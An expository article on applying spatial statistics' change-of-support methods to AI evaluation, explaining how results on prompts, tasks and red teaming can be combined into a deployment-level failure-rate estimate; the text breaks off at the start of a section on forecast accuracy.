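# Change of support in AI evaluation: from results on prompts, tasks and deployments to an estimate of a model's risk

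## Measuring on one unit and concluding about another

Change of support is the problem of estimating a quantity on one kind of unit from measurements on another kind. The name comes from spatial statistics, the study of data tied to places. *On the change of support problem for spatio-temporal data* (Gelfand, Zhu and Carlin, 2001) describes a typical case. In the summer of 1995, at most ten stations measured ozone in the Atlanta area, and researchers wanted to relate ozone to children's emergency visits for asthma. They had total visits for each of the area's 162 zip codes, so they first had to use the station readings to estimate average ozone for each zip code, including those with no station.

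AI testing raises the same kind of problem. Suppose a developer is about to release a new language model, a program that answers written requests (prompts). Testers have sent the model several hundred prompts, many times each, and recorded how often the answer was unacceptable. They have also run the model as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task, and scored each task as a pass or a fail. The developer also has counts of failures in an earlier model's traffic (its real use by customers). The release decision concerns a different unit from all of these, namely the new model, inside the products that will contain it, over the months people will use it.

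Published results often leave this step unstated. Schwartz and Waters (2026) object in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate", which measures how often a model makes things up, rarely comes with an account of "11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions".

### The units of an evaluation

From small to large, the usual units are these:

- A single answer, from one run of the model. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.
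- A prompt, together with whatever else the model receives at that moment, such as standing instructions or earlier messages.
- A task, which for an agent may involve dozens of prompts and actions.
- A benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring them.
- A model with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions.
- A deployment: one product, with its users and its safeguards, over some period.

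The units overlap, although their order suggests that each lies inside the next, as streets lie inside zip codes. Some benchmark prompts never occur in a given deployment, and most of what occurs there is not in any benchmark. Two benchmarks can also share prompts but measure different things. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated eleven benchmarks on eight aspects of how a model deals with its user. Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, touched on four of these aspects, while Arena-Hard, whose makers selected its prompts from Chatbot Arena, touched on one.

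A deployed model's behaviour also depends on its scaffold and context. Vishwarupe and colleagues write this as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *B* is deployed behaviour, *M* the model, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context of use. They imagine two clinics using the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first. Tests of the model alone cannot distinguish these deployments. In their experiment with three models, four scaffolds and 180 transcripts, a scaffold that prompted the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. So a developer cannot safely assume that a scaffold will change a new model's score by as much as it changed the old one's.

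### A case with three kinds of test

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how hard the units are to combine. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing: model testing, to confirm what a system can do; red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave; and field testing, to see how people engage with it in regular use. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe. Each application had one or more of three jobs: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's dietary needs, or planning a trip.

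Model testing used sixteen fixed prompts, listed in NIST's report on the pilot (2025). Eight were for the meal planner, all from one conversation about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. For the other two levels, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers held their own conversations. Annotators then labelled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the programme turned these labels and answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, using a tree. The lower branches combine the answers with means and medians, and at the top the highest of the three testing levels becomes the overall score. For comparison, the last column below gives the plain mean of the three levels, which is not part of ARIA.

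| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | ARIA's score (maximum) | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different job. Within a row, though, the levels disagree. The meal planner looked worst on the scripted prompts and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. If users missed the faults, the scripted-prompt score of 6.30 is the better guide to the deployment. If the prompts were unlike real use, the ordinary-user score of 2.80 is better. The pilot cannot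 show which explanation is right, and the maximum rule takes the overall score from the level with the least data. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores come from small samples. The scores have no margin of uncertainty yet, which is one reason they decline to rank the models. NIST's own slides on the programme present the score as the whole tree rather than the number at its top.

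The choice of jobs requires a larger inference. In its instructions to red teamers, NIST presents television spoilers as a stand-in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. The pilot doesn't measure how well a model's ability to withhold spoilers for *Friends* predicts its ability to withhold any of these kinds of information.

### Support, point, block and target quantity

The support of a measurement is the unit it refers to. In a 2002 review, partly reproduced in Paige (2017), *Combining Incompatible Spatial Data*, the statisticians Carol Gotway and Linda Young define it as the size or volume, shape and orientation associated with each data value. They write that changing the support, usually by averaging, "creates a new variable", related to the old one but with different statistical properties. For example, a zip code's average ozone varies less than ozone at a street corner.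 Support also includes the time period, so a day of traffic and a month of traffic are different units.

A point is the smallest unit measured. In AI evaluation, the natural choice is a prompt in its context. A block is a larger unit made up of many points, such as a family of tasks or a deployment. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (Fuentes and Patterson, 2026), a review of fifty years of spatial statistics, distinguishes three supports: the support of the observations, the support on which a process operates, and the support on which someone must decide. The developer observes prompts and tasks but decides about a deployment.

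The target quantity is the exact number to be estimated, including which units it covers and how much weight each one gets. Two people can look at the same results with different targets in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), another NIST publication, distinguishes two targets for benchmarks. As the trade site Executive Gov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a wider population of similar questions. If the target is benchmark accuracy on a set of 500 questions, the only uncertainty comes from the model's randomness between runs. If the target is generalized accuracy, the choice of those 500 questions adds uncertainty, and the margin of error is usually wider.

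For failures in real use, the target also needs a denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, lists an undefined "exposure opportunity" as one way an evaluation of a deployed system can fail. Forty failures in a month might mean forty per million conversations or forty per thousand users, and a new model that holds longer conversations could lower one rate while raising the other.

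### Four directions of inference

Gelfand and colleagues distinguish four problems according to what one has and what one wants.

In point-to-point prediction, measurements from the Atlanta stations yield an estimate for a street corner without a station. Similarly, a tester with results on 500 prompts may want to estimate the failure probability on a prompt that nobody has run.

Going from points to blocks means using the stations' readings to estimate an average for a zip code. The developer's main problem is similar, because the developer must use results on separate prompts to estimate a failure rate for, say, all the medical questions users will ask the model next month. The estimate is an average over the block, so it needs a weight for every part of the block.

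Inference from blocks to points goes the other way. *Geostatistical COVID-19 infection risk maps for Portugal* starts from infection rates for whole municipalities and produces a fine-grained risk map. A developer faces the same task when they know only the total failure count for a month and want to know how likely one particular kind of request is to fail. This kind of inference can easily mislead, as a classic example from the 1930 US census shows (Craigmile, 2014, *Spatial change-of-support and misalignment problems*). States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), although foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

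*Bayesian Spatial Change of Support for Count-Valued Survey Data* (2014) covers the block-to-block case, using survey counts for census tracts or states, such as the number of people in poverty, to estimate counts for other areas that the user chooses. Similarly, an AI developer might use failure counts from one product over the past quarter to estimate the failure rate in a different product over the next quarter. If the model has changed in the meantime, the developer must also make an assumption about how the old and new models are related, which none of the spatial examples requires.

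### Prior, posterior and credible interval

Gelfand and colleagues solve all four problems with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before the data are observed. The analysis then uses the data to update the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

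If a tester begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, runs one prompt 100 times and sees no failure, the credible interval for that prompt's failure rate is 0.03% to 3.6%. Another 900 runs without a failure would lower the upper end to about 0.4%, but the interval would still apply only to that prompt. The runs provide information about a different prompt only if the tester assumes that the two are related.

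With such assumptions, Gelfand and colleagues estimated the ozone level at one unmonitored point in Atlanta on 15 July 1995 as 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.040 to 0.334. For the zip code around it, the estimate was nearly the same, 0.123, but the interval was narrower, from 0.055 to 0.270, because highs and lows inside the zip code partly cancel. When they used the readings from all 31 days of July, the interval for the zip code narrowed to between 0.112 and 0.161. That further narrowing relies on their assumption that the pattern of dependence between places stayed the same throughout the month.

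### How far the correspondence goes

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no paper on AI evaluation that uses the term "change of support". The correspondence below therefore connects two literatures that developed separately, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The closest work is probably *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which groups prompts by their embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts) and allows for dependence within each group.

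| Spatial statistics | AI evaluation | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A prompt in its context | Fair |
| Region under study | All the prompts and situations that could occur | Doubtful: there is no map of them and no agreed set of coordinates |
| Distance | Difference between two prompts, for example between their embeddings | Doubtful: prompts with similar wording may fail for unrelated reasons |
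| Level at a location | Probability that the model fails on the prompt | Doubtful if the value is a bare pass or fail |
| Measurement error | Variation between runs, and mistakes in scoring | Good |
| Block | A family of tasks, or a deployment | Fair, though the evaluator draws the boundaries |
| Area | Share of real use | Doubtful: an atlas gives the area of a county, but shares of use need estimating and they shift |
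| Stations placed where pollution is high | Prompts chosen because testers expect failure | Good |

The row on pass and fail results comes from a warning by Gelfand and colleagues. Their block average makes sense for rainfall or ozone, which have a level at every point. They rule it out for most proportions, such as the share of residents with a degree, because each individual either has one or does not. An evaluator can get round this by taking the probability of failure as the value at each prompt and treating every pass or fail as a noisy reading of it. That unobserved function from prompts to probabilities is the failure surface. Evaluators need to test whether it is smooth enough for them to use results on one prompt to estimate the probability of failure on another.

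An average weighted by population is a closer counterpart to what AI evaluation needs than an average over land area. Fuentes and Patterson point out that a study of exposure to pollution may need to weight its average by where people live, and that this can lead to a different conclusion from the average over land. In AI evaluation, the weights would come from the deployment distribution, which is how often different inputs and situations occur in real use.

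Researchers disagree about how to estimate a model's risk from evaluation results, and most hold one of four views. On the sampling view, a developer should test on real use or a close copy of it, for instance by replaying recent conversations with the new model, so that the results are already weighted by use. On the pooling view, the developer should sort results into groups, use data from the other groups to improve estimates for those with few data, and reweight the groups by their share of use. On the mapping view, the developer should place prompts in a space and estimate failure between the tested ones, as the Atlanta analysis does for ozone. On the profile view, different kinds of evidence measure different things, so the developer should report them side by side rather than combine them into a single number.

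## How spatial statistics gets from points to areas

The statistical model of Gelfand and colleagues assumes that ozone has a level at every point in Atlanta, and each monitoring station measures the level at one point. To estimate the average over a zip code, a statistician needs a rule for how the levels at different points are related, and the rest of the method follows from that rule by calculation.

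### From a surface to the average over a block

Let *Y*(*s*) be the height of the surface at point *s*. The value for a block *B* with area |*B*| is the average of all the heights inside it:

*Y*(*B*) = (1/|*B*|) ∫ *Y*(*s*) d*s*, with the integral over all points *s* in *B*

This formula gives every part of the block equal weight. *Spatial Latent Gaussian Modelling with Change of Support* (Chacón-Montalván, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version with a weighting function inside the integral, so that some points can count more than others. A failure rate weighted by real use requires this kind of weighting.

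Nobody knows the surface between the stations, so Gelfand and colleagues describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability model for an unknown function in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. Its mean function gives the expected height at each point, and its covariance function describes how strongly the heights at any two points vary together. For Atlanta they used a constant mean and the covariance function σ² exp(−φ*d*), where *d* is the distance between the points, σ² is the variance at a single point, and φ controls how fast the covariance falls with distance. This covariance function is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the separation of two points, not on where in the city they lie.

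An average of jointly normal quantities is itself normal, and it is jointly normal with the quantities that went into it. So the stations' readings and the block average have a joint normal distribution, and the covariance function supplies all of its entries:

- *H* is the table of covariances between each pair of readings.
- *h* is the list of covariances between each reading and the block average. To get one entry, the statistician averages the covariance between that station and every point in the block.
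- *v* is the variance of the block average before anyone has taken a reading. It equals the average covariance over all pairs of points in the block, so it is smaller than σ² unless the whole block rises and falls together.

Let *y* be the readings, *m* their expected values and μ the expected value of the block average. A standard result for normal distributions then gives the distribution of the block average once the readings are in. It is normal, with

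mean = μ + *h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹(*y* − *m*)

variance = *v* − *h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*h*

The first formula starts from the expected value and adjusts it by how far each reading was from its own expected value, using the weights in *h*ᵀ*H*⁻¹. A station gets more weight if it lies in or near the block, and less if a nearby station gives much the same information. The second formula starts from the variance before the readings and subtracts the part that the readings explain.

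The second formula does not include the readings *y*, so if the covariance function is fixed in advance, a surprising reading moves the estimate but does not change the width of the interval. An evaluator would then report the same margin of error whether the test results fitted the covariance function well or badly. Surprising readings can widen the interval only if the evaluator estimates σ² and φ from the data.

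### An example with two points

Suppose the region is a line, the surface has a known mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the covariance between two points is exp(−distance). Someone has measured 11 at position 0 and 12 at position 1, and wants the surface's average between those positions.

The covariance between the two readings is exp(−1), or 0.37. Each reading's covariance with the average is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63, and the variance of the average before taking the readings into account is 2 exp(−1), or 0.74. The formulas give each reading a weight of 0.46. The estimate is 10 + 0.46 × 1 + 0.46 × 2, or about 11.4, and its variance is 0.74 − 0.58, or about 0.15.

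Applying the same steps to the midpoint of the interval gives almost the same estimate, 11.3, but a variance of 0.46, three times that for the average. The 95% interval runs from 10.6 to 12.1 for the average and from 10.0 to 12.7 for the midpoint. The average is more certain because peaks and dips partly cancel, as they did for the Atlanta zip code.

The value at the centre of a block is therefore a poor substitute for the value of the whole block. An earlier study of the Atlanta data estimated ozone at the centre of each zip code and used that estimate for the whole zip code. Gelfand and colleagues object that this misrepresents the variability within the zip code, and that the study then treated its estimates as observations. When a health study treats ozone estimates as observations, its conclusions about asthma don't reflect the uncertainty in those estimates.

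Small changes to the example show how much the result depends on the assumptions. The table gives the variance of each estimate when the covariance fades ten times as fast with distance, and when the mean is unknown and must also be estimated from the two readings.

| Covariance | Quantity | Variance, mean known | Variance, mean unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−distance) | Average over the interval | 0.15 | 0.16 |
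| exp(−distance) | Midpoint | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| exp(−10 × distance) | Average over the interval | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| exp(−10 × distance) | Midpoint | 1.00 | 1.49 |

With the fast-fading covariance and a known mean, the readings reduce the variance of the average only from 0.18 to 0.16. The variance is low mainly because many independent peaks and dips cancel around the mean. Without the assumption that the mean is known, the variance triples. An evaluator has the same problem when the result on one prompt is a poor predictor of results on neighbouring prompts. A narrow interval for the average would depend on knowing the overall failure rate, and two prompts at the edges of a block are a weak basis for estimating it.

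### Irregular blocks and uncertain parameters

Integrals over a zip code have no simple formula, so Gelfand and colleagues use Monte Carlo integration. They draw points uniformly at random over the block and replace each integral with an average over those points. This works if the surface is continuous, because the average over the points then approaches the average over the block as the number of points grows. Chacón-Montalván and colleagues note that the accuracy depends on the number of points and how they are drawn, and that discussions of the method often neglect this error.

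In AI evaluation, the scattered points could be prompts drawn at random from real traffic. Common kinds of request would then turn up more often, which would supply the weights automatically. The evaluator would need to know where these prompts lie in relation to the tested ones, but would not have to run the new model on them. (Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating integrals from a few evaluations of a function, uses the same formulas.)

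So far σ², φ and the mean have been known numbers. In practice they are uncertain, and Gelfand and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. They give each parameter a prior and use simulation to draw many plausible sets of parameters from the posterior.
2. For each set, they work out the normal distribution of the block average and draw one value from it.
3. They take the median of all these values as the estimate and the middle 95% as the credible interval.

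The interval therefore accounts for the gaps between stations and uncertainty about the covariance function's parameters, but not for the possibility that the function has the wrong form.

### The Atlanta ozone study

Gelfand and colleagues applied this to the 36 zip codes within the city of Atlanta, using 3,743 random points, an average of about 104 per zip code, and readings from 10 monitors. They also estimated ozone at two points, A and B, on opposite sides of one zip code in the south of the city. They fitted the model twice, once to the readings for 15 July 1995 and once to the readings for all 31 days of July. The results below from both fits are for 15 July.

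| Place | Estimate, one day | Estimate, whole month | 95% interval, one day | 95% interval, whole month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.040–0.334 | 0.111–0.169 |
| Point B | 0.116 | 0.131 | 0.031–0.393 | 0.098–0.169 |
| East-central zip code | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.055–0.270 | 0.121–0.155 |
| South-central zip code (contains A and B) | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.055–0.270 | 0.112–0.161 |
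| Northern zip code | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.040–0.283 | 0.084–0.140 |

The estimates for A and B differ because the fitted surface slopes between them, whereas an analysis based on zip code centres would have given both the same value. Intervals were narrower for larger zip codes, where the estimate averages over more area, and for those near a monitor.

Adding the rest of the month cut the interval for point A to about a fifth of its width. To use the other days, Gelfand and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two readings is the product of a spatial part and a temporal part. They estimated the correlation from one day to the next at 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.52. The product form also makes the calculation manageable, because the computer can use a 10-by-10 table and a 31-by-31 table instead of one table for all 310 readings.

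The prior probably accounts for some of the width of the one-day intervals. The interval for point A spans a factor of eight, but the high and low readings the paper highlights for that day, 0.144 and 0.076, differ by less than a factor of two. Ten readings can do little to correct a prior that allows for large variation. The paper describes its analyses as mainly illustrative and does not check the intervals by leaving out a monitor and predicting its readings. It therefore shows how the method works and how much an interval can narrow, but not whether the narrow intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

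Pan and Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Spatially-Temporally Misaligned Data Using Predictive Stacking*, study the same question about ozone and asthma on a larger scale. They have 15,725 monthly averages from about 200 monitoring sites in California, but the rates of emergency visits for asthma are for whole counties and years. Their blocks therefore extend over time as well as space, and the formulas average the covariance over both. The data provide little information about some parameters, such as the rate at which correlation fades. Pan and Banerjee also handle this uncertainty differently, by fitting the model for a range of candidate values and combining the results with weights chosen for good prediction.

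### Counts for areas that do not line up

Ozone can be averaged over a zip code, but much public data consists of counts, such as the number of people in poverty in a census tract. The areas with counts often overlap only partly with the areas of interest. The simplest remedy is to split each count in proportion to land area, so that a district containing half of a tract gets half of its poor residents. Gelfand and colleagues call this naive, since people cluster. The method also gives no measure of uncertainty. Mugglin, Carlin and colleagues (1999) complain in *Bayesian Areal Interpolation, Estimation, and Smoothing* that this fault was common in mapping software of the time.

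Mugglin and Carlin proposed a Bayesian alternative in 1998. They cut the map along the boundaries of both the areas with data and the target areas, so that each piece lies inside one area of each kind. They model the count in each piece with a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of separate events. The counts for the pieces within an area add up to the area's count, and a statistician can regroup the pieces into the target areas. Bradley, Wikle and Holan point out in *Bayesian Spatial Change of Support for Count-Valued Survey Data* that this takes a lot of bookkeeping, and that each new set of target areas requires fitting the model again.

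Their own method starts from points. Each point has a population density and a probability that an event happens to a person there, and the expected count for any area is the integral of the product of the two over that area. After fitting the model once, they can add up the result over any boundaries. They used it to convert poverty estimates for 2,166 census tracts in New York into estimates for the city's community districts, which the census does not cover. They had no data below the tract level, so they had to assume that people and poverty are spread evenly within each tract. The method therefore still splits a tract by land area, but it adds smoothing between tracts and a measure of uncertainty.

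In all 50 simulated data sets, their method came closer to the true counts than simple splitting did. But the simulation gave every household the same 50% chance of an event, so it tested how well the method handles uneven population, not uneven risk. In AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a test where some kinds of request are known to be more common than others but every request is equally likely to fail.

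*A Bayesian Multiscale Integrated Abundance Model for Estimating Latent Opioid Misuse Prevalence* (Hepler, White and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people misuse opioids in each part of Ohio, a number that nobody has counted. It combines counts of overdose deaths and treatment admissions in 88 counties with counts of the doses of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, given by ambulance crews in 1,063 zip code areas. Cutting the map along both sets of boundaries gives 1,670 pieces. The model treats each count as the number of people who misuse opioids multiplied by the chance that such a person dies, seeks treatment or needs naloxone.

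These counts do not determine the overall level of misuse, since a hundred deaths could come from a thousand people at high risk or from ten thousand at lower risk. Hepler and colleagues set the level with a survey that estimates misuse statewide. An AI developer who has user complaints by product and flagged conversations by topic could divide the data in the same way, into combinations of product and topic, but would face the same ambiguity. Few complaints could mean that failures are rare or that users rarely report them. To tell which, the developer would need a separate estimate of the failure rate, for instance from a random sample of conversations checked by people.

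### Yes-or-no results and the log-odds surface

Gelfand and colleagues rule out most proportions and state two other limits to their approach. The first is that only prediction at new points makes sense for data that are not continuous, such as passes and fails. The second is that with one set of readings there is little hope of telling a normal distribution from one with heavier tails, in which extreme values are more common. Unlike the weather of 15 July, a prompt can be rerun, but the reruns are further readings of the same failure surface. They give a more precise estimate of how often the tested prompts fail, but don't show how extreme the failure rates of untested prompts might be.

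The usual remedy for yes-or-no data comes from Diggle, Moyeed and Tawn's *Model-based geostatistics* (1998). They assume that a smooth, unobserved surface sets the probability of an event at each point. In one application, they estimated a surface of relative risk in north-west England for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Their data were the number of campylobacter cases among all recorded gut infections in each postcode.

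Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, while a Gaussian process can take any value. The surface therefore describes the log-odds, which for a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −6 to about 0.25%. Lancaster University's *Continuous Spatial Variation* gives an example from a malaria survey in the Gambia. There, the log-odds that a child has malaria parasites in the blood are the sum of three parts:

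- the effects of known factors, such as age and the use of a bed net
- a smooth surface *S*(*x*), which takes similar values in villages near each other
- a separate term for each village, unrelated to its neighbours

The last term is a nugget, the variation that remains between points almost no distance apart. In AI evaluation, the known factors might be the topic and language of a prompt, and the nugget would cover whatever makes two nearly identical prompts fail at different rates.

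With this remedy, the formulas for block averages apply to the log-odds, but a developer wants the average probability, and converting the average log-odds into a probability gives a different number. Suppose the log-odds of failure across the prompts in a deployment follow a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. The mean log-odds correspond to a failure rate of 0.25%, but the average failure rate is about 1.4%. In a million conversations of one prompt each, that is about 14,000 failures instead of 2,500.

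The two numbers differ because probability is not a linear function of log-odds. A prompt two standard deviations above the mean log-odds fails 12% of the time, while one two standard deviations below it fails 0.005% of the time. The first raises the average failure rate far more than the second lowers it. In this example, the worst 2.3% of prompts produce almost two-fifths of all failures.

The correct procedure is to convert the log-odds to a probability at each point and then take the weighted average. This avoids the error, but the answer then depends heavily on the spread of the log-odds. With a mean of −6, a standard deviation of 1 gives an average failure rate of 0.4%, and a standard deviation of 3 gives 4.3%. An evaluator who has tested a few hundred prompts and seen hardly any failures may be unable to tell these cases apart.

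Gelfand and colleagues' study has a milder version of the problem because it models the logarithm of ozone. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. The difference is small if ozone varies little within a zip code. But failure rates can differ by a factor of a thousand between prompts, so an evaluator cannot ignore the difference.

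### How the nugget and the weights affect the interval

The nugget complicates the last step from points to a block. On the original scale of the surface, it matters little for a large block, because thousands of unrelated ups and downs cancel. On the log-odds scale, it adds to the spread and so raises the average rate when failures are rare. Zhang, Finley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Modeling of Incompatible Spatial Data* that the integral of pure noise over a continuous area is not well defined. They therefore assign the noise to small cells of a fixed size, in their case squares of forest three metres across.

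Paige, Fuglstad and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Aggregation with Respect to a Population Distribution*, show how badly this choice can go wrong. They study newborn deaths in Kenya, using a log-odds surface with a nugget for each small cluster of households. In the real survey data, the nugget made up about two-thirds of the variation in the log-odds. Some earlier studies laid a grid over the map and drew one nugget per grid cell, so a finer grid gave more nuggets to average and a narrower interval. Paige and colleagues simulated 100 populations and predicted death rates for the 17 constituencies of Nairobi. With one nugget per cell, the 95% interval was 8 deaths per thousand wide on a 200-metre grid and 60 on a 25-kilometre grid, although the data and the fitted surface were the same.

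Assigning one nugget to each real cluster of households, or averaging the nugget out after converting to probabilities, gave nearly the same intervals on every grid. But the 95% intervals contained the true death rate only 86% to 88% of the time. Also simulating which individual children died raised coverage to 94%, because in a small population the actual death rate can differ by chance from the underlying risk. An evaluator must likewise choose whether to estimate the probability that a product's conversations fail or the share that will actually fail next month. For a product with a few thousand conversations, estimating the share requires a wider interval.

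In *Spatially continuous modelling of aggregated outcome data*, Villejo, Diggle and colleagues (2026) present a method that applies the steps in the correct order to data reported as block totals or averages. The method adds the effects of known factors to a smooth surface at each small cell, converts each sum to the scale of the data, and only then takes the weighted average over the block. They compared it with two common shortcuts. One places each block's data at the block's centre, and the other models only the blocks and the relations between neighbours.

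In simulations with a continuous measurement, the version based on centres did about as well as the new method, because no conversion is needed and averaging early or late gives the same result. With counts, which do need a conversion, both shortcuts gave biased estimates of the effects of the known factors, and for some blocks their 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The new method's intervals had close to 95% coverage.

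The shortcuts beat the new method for counts when the surface varied over short distances, on a score that rewards both accurate predictions and realistic estimates of their uncertainty. The paper also applied all three methods to hospital admissions for heart disease in England, starting from totals for 322 local authorities. The neighbour model was best at predicting the total for an authority left out of the fit. The new method's advantage was that it could also estimate rates for the 32,844 small areas inside the authorities, though the paper has no admissions data for those areas to check the estimates against. A developer who wants only a total for a familiar kind of block may therefore gain little from modelling the whole surface. There is more reason to model it when the block is new, or when the developer needs to know which requests fail.

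### What evaluation data would have to satisfy

An evaluator who wants to estimate a model's failure rate in this way has to defend the following assumptions:

- The target is an average of failure probabilities over a defined block, and the evaluator knows how much weight each part of the block gets. *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) notes that a map-based estimate for an area requires the size, location and characteristics of every cluster of people in it. A properly designed random sample avoids this, because its sampling weights already contain the information.
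- Each prompt in its context has a definite probability of failure, and repeated runs are independent draws with that probability. Scoring mistakes are either negligible or part of the statistical model.
- Every prompt has a position, including those in real use that nobody has tested, and prompts that are close together have similar log-odds of failure.
- One covariance function holds everywhere. This would be false if failures varied gradually across cooking questions but abruptly across chemistry questions.
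- The log-odds are jointly normal, even at the upper end, where a few prompts can account for a large share of the failures.
- The evaluator can separate the smooth part of the surface from the nugget. This takes pairs of very similar prompts as well as repeated runs of the same prompt.
- Testers did not choose prompts because they expected them to fail, or else the statistical model allows for how they chose.
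- The surface is the same in testing and in use, with the same AI model, scaffold and safeguards, and it stays the same for the whole period that the estimate covers. If it changes, the statistical model has to describe how.

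## First view: sample real use directly

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by drawing conversations at random from real use, running the model on them and counting the failures. The sample already has the right weights, and nobody has to decide which prompts are close to each other.

### The estimate and its margin of error

Let *w*(*s*) be the share of real use that falls on prompt *s*, and *p*(*s*) the probability that the model fails on it. The target is the weighted average

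*P* = Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*), summed over all prompts

Suppose the developer draws *n* prompts at random, with each prompt's chance of selection equal to its share of use, and runs the model once on each. Before the draw, every run has the same probability *P* of failing. If *K* runs fail, the estimate of *P* is *K*/*n*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). Since *P* is unknown, the developer substitutes *K*/*n* for it in this formula.

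Neither formula contains a covariance function, so the estimate is equally good whether the failure surface is smooth or jumps between almost identical prompts. Statisticians call this design-based estimation because the uncertainty comes from the random draw, which the developer controls, rather than from a model of the surface, which may be wrong.

In the earlier example of a deployment where about 1.4% of conversations fail, the estimated failure rate depended heavily on the spread of the log-odds. A random sample of 10,000 conversations gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 1.6% without our knowing that spread.

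Testing new prompts reduces the variance of the estimate more than rerunning old ones. If the developer runs each of *n* prompts *m* times, the variance is (*V* + *W*/*m*)/*n*, where *V* is the variance of the failure probability between prompts and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Reruns reduce only the contribution from *W*, while new prompts reduce the contributions from both *V* and *W*.

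When failures are rare, the standard error is close to √*K*/*n*, so the relative precision depends on the number of failures. A hundred failures give a standard error of 10% of the estimate, and four failures give 50%. With no failures the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong, so the developer needs a different argument. If the true rate is *P*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *P*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*nP*), which falls to 5% when *nP* is about 3. So after *n* clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that *P* is below roughly 3/*n*. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same relation to 100,000 conversations, where a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of turning up at least once.

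If a hundred runs on randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, the average failure rate for the whole deployment is below about 3%, although a few prompts might still fail every time. A hundred clean runs on a single prompt would not support that conclusion.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An unreleased model has no real use to sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, get round this with conversations that users had with an earlier model. They work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

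1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
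5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The statistical guarantee now covers old conversations with one new reply at the end. Extending the estimate to the new deployment still requires assuming that people will bring the new model much the same requests. It also requires assuming that a single reply is enough, even though the old model wrote the earlier replies and no user reacts to the new one. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

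The analysis used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The sample covers ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products, so it doesn't represent all use of the models.

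Because the grader is the same before and after release, the comparison tests forecasts of what the grader will flag. If the grader missed half of all cases both times, the forecast could look perfect even though the true rate was twice the forecast rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

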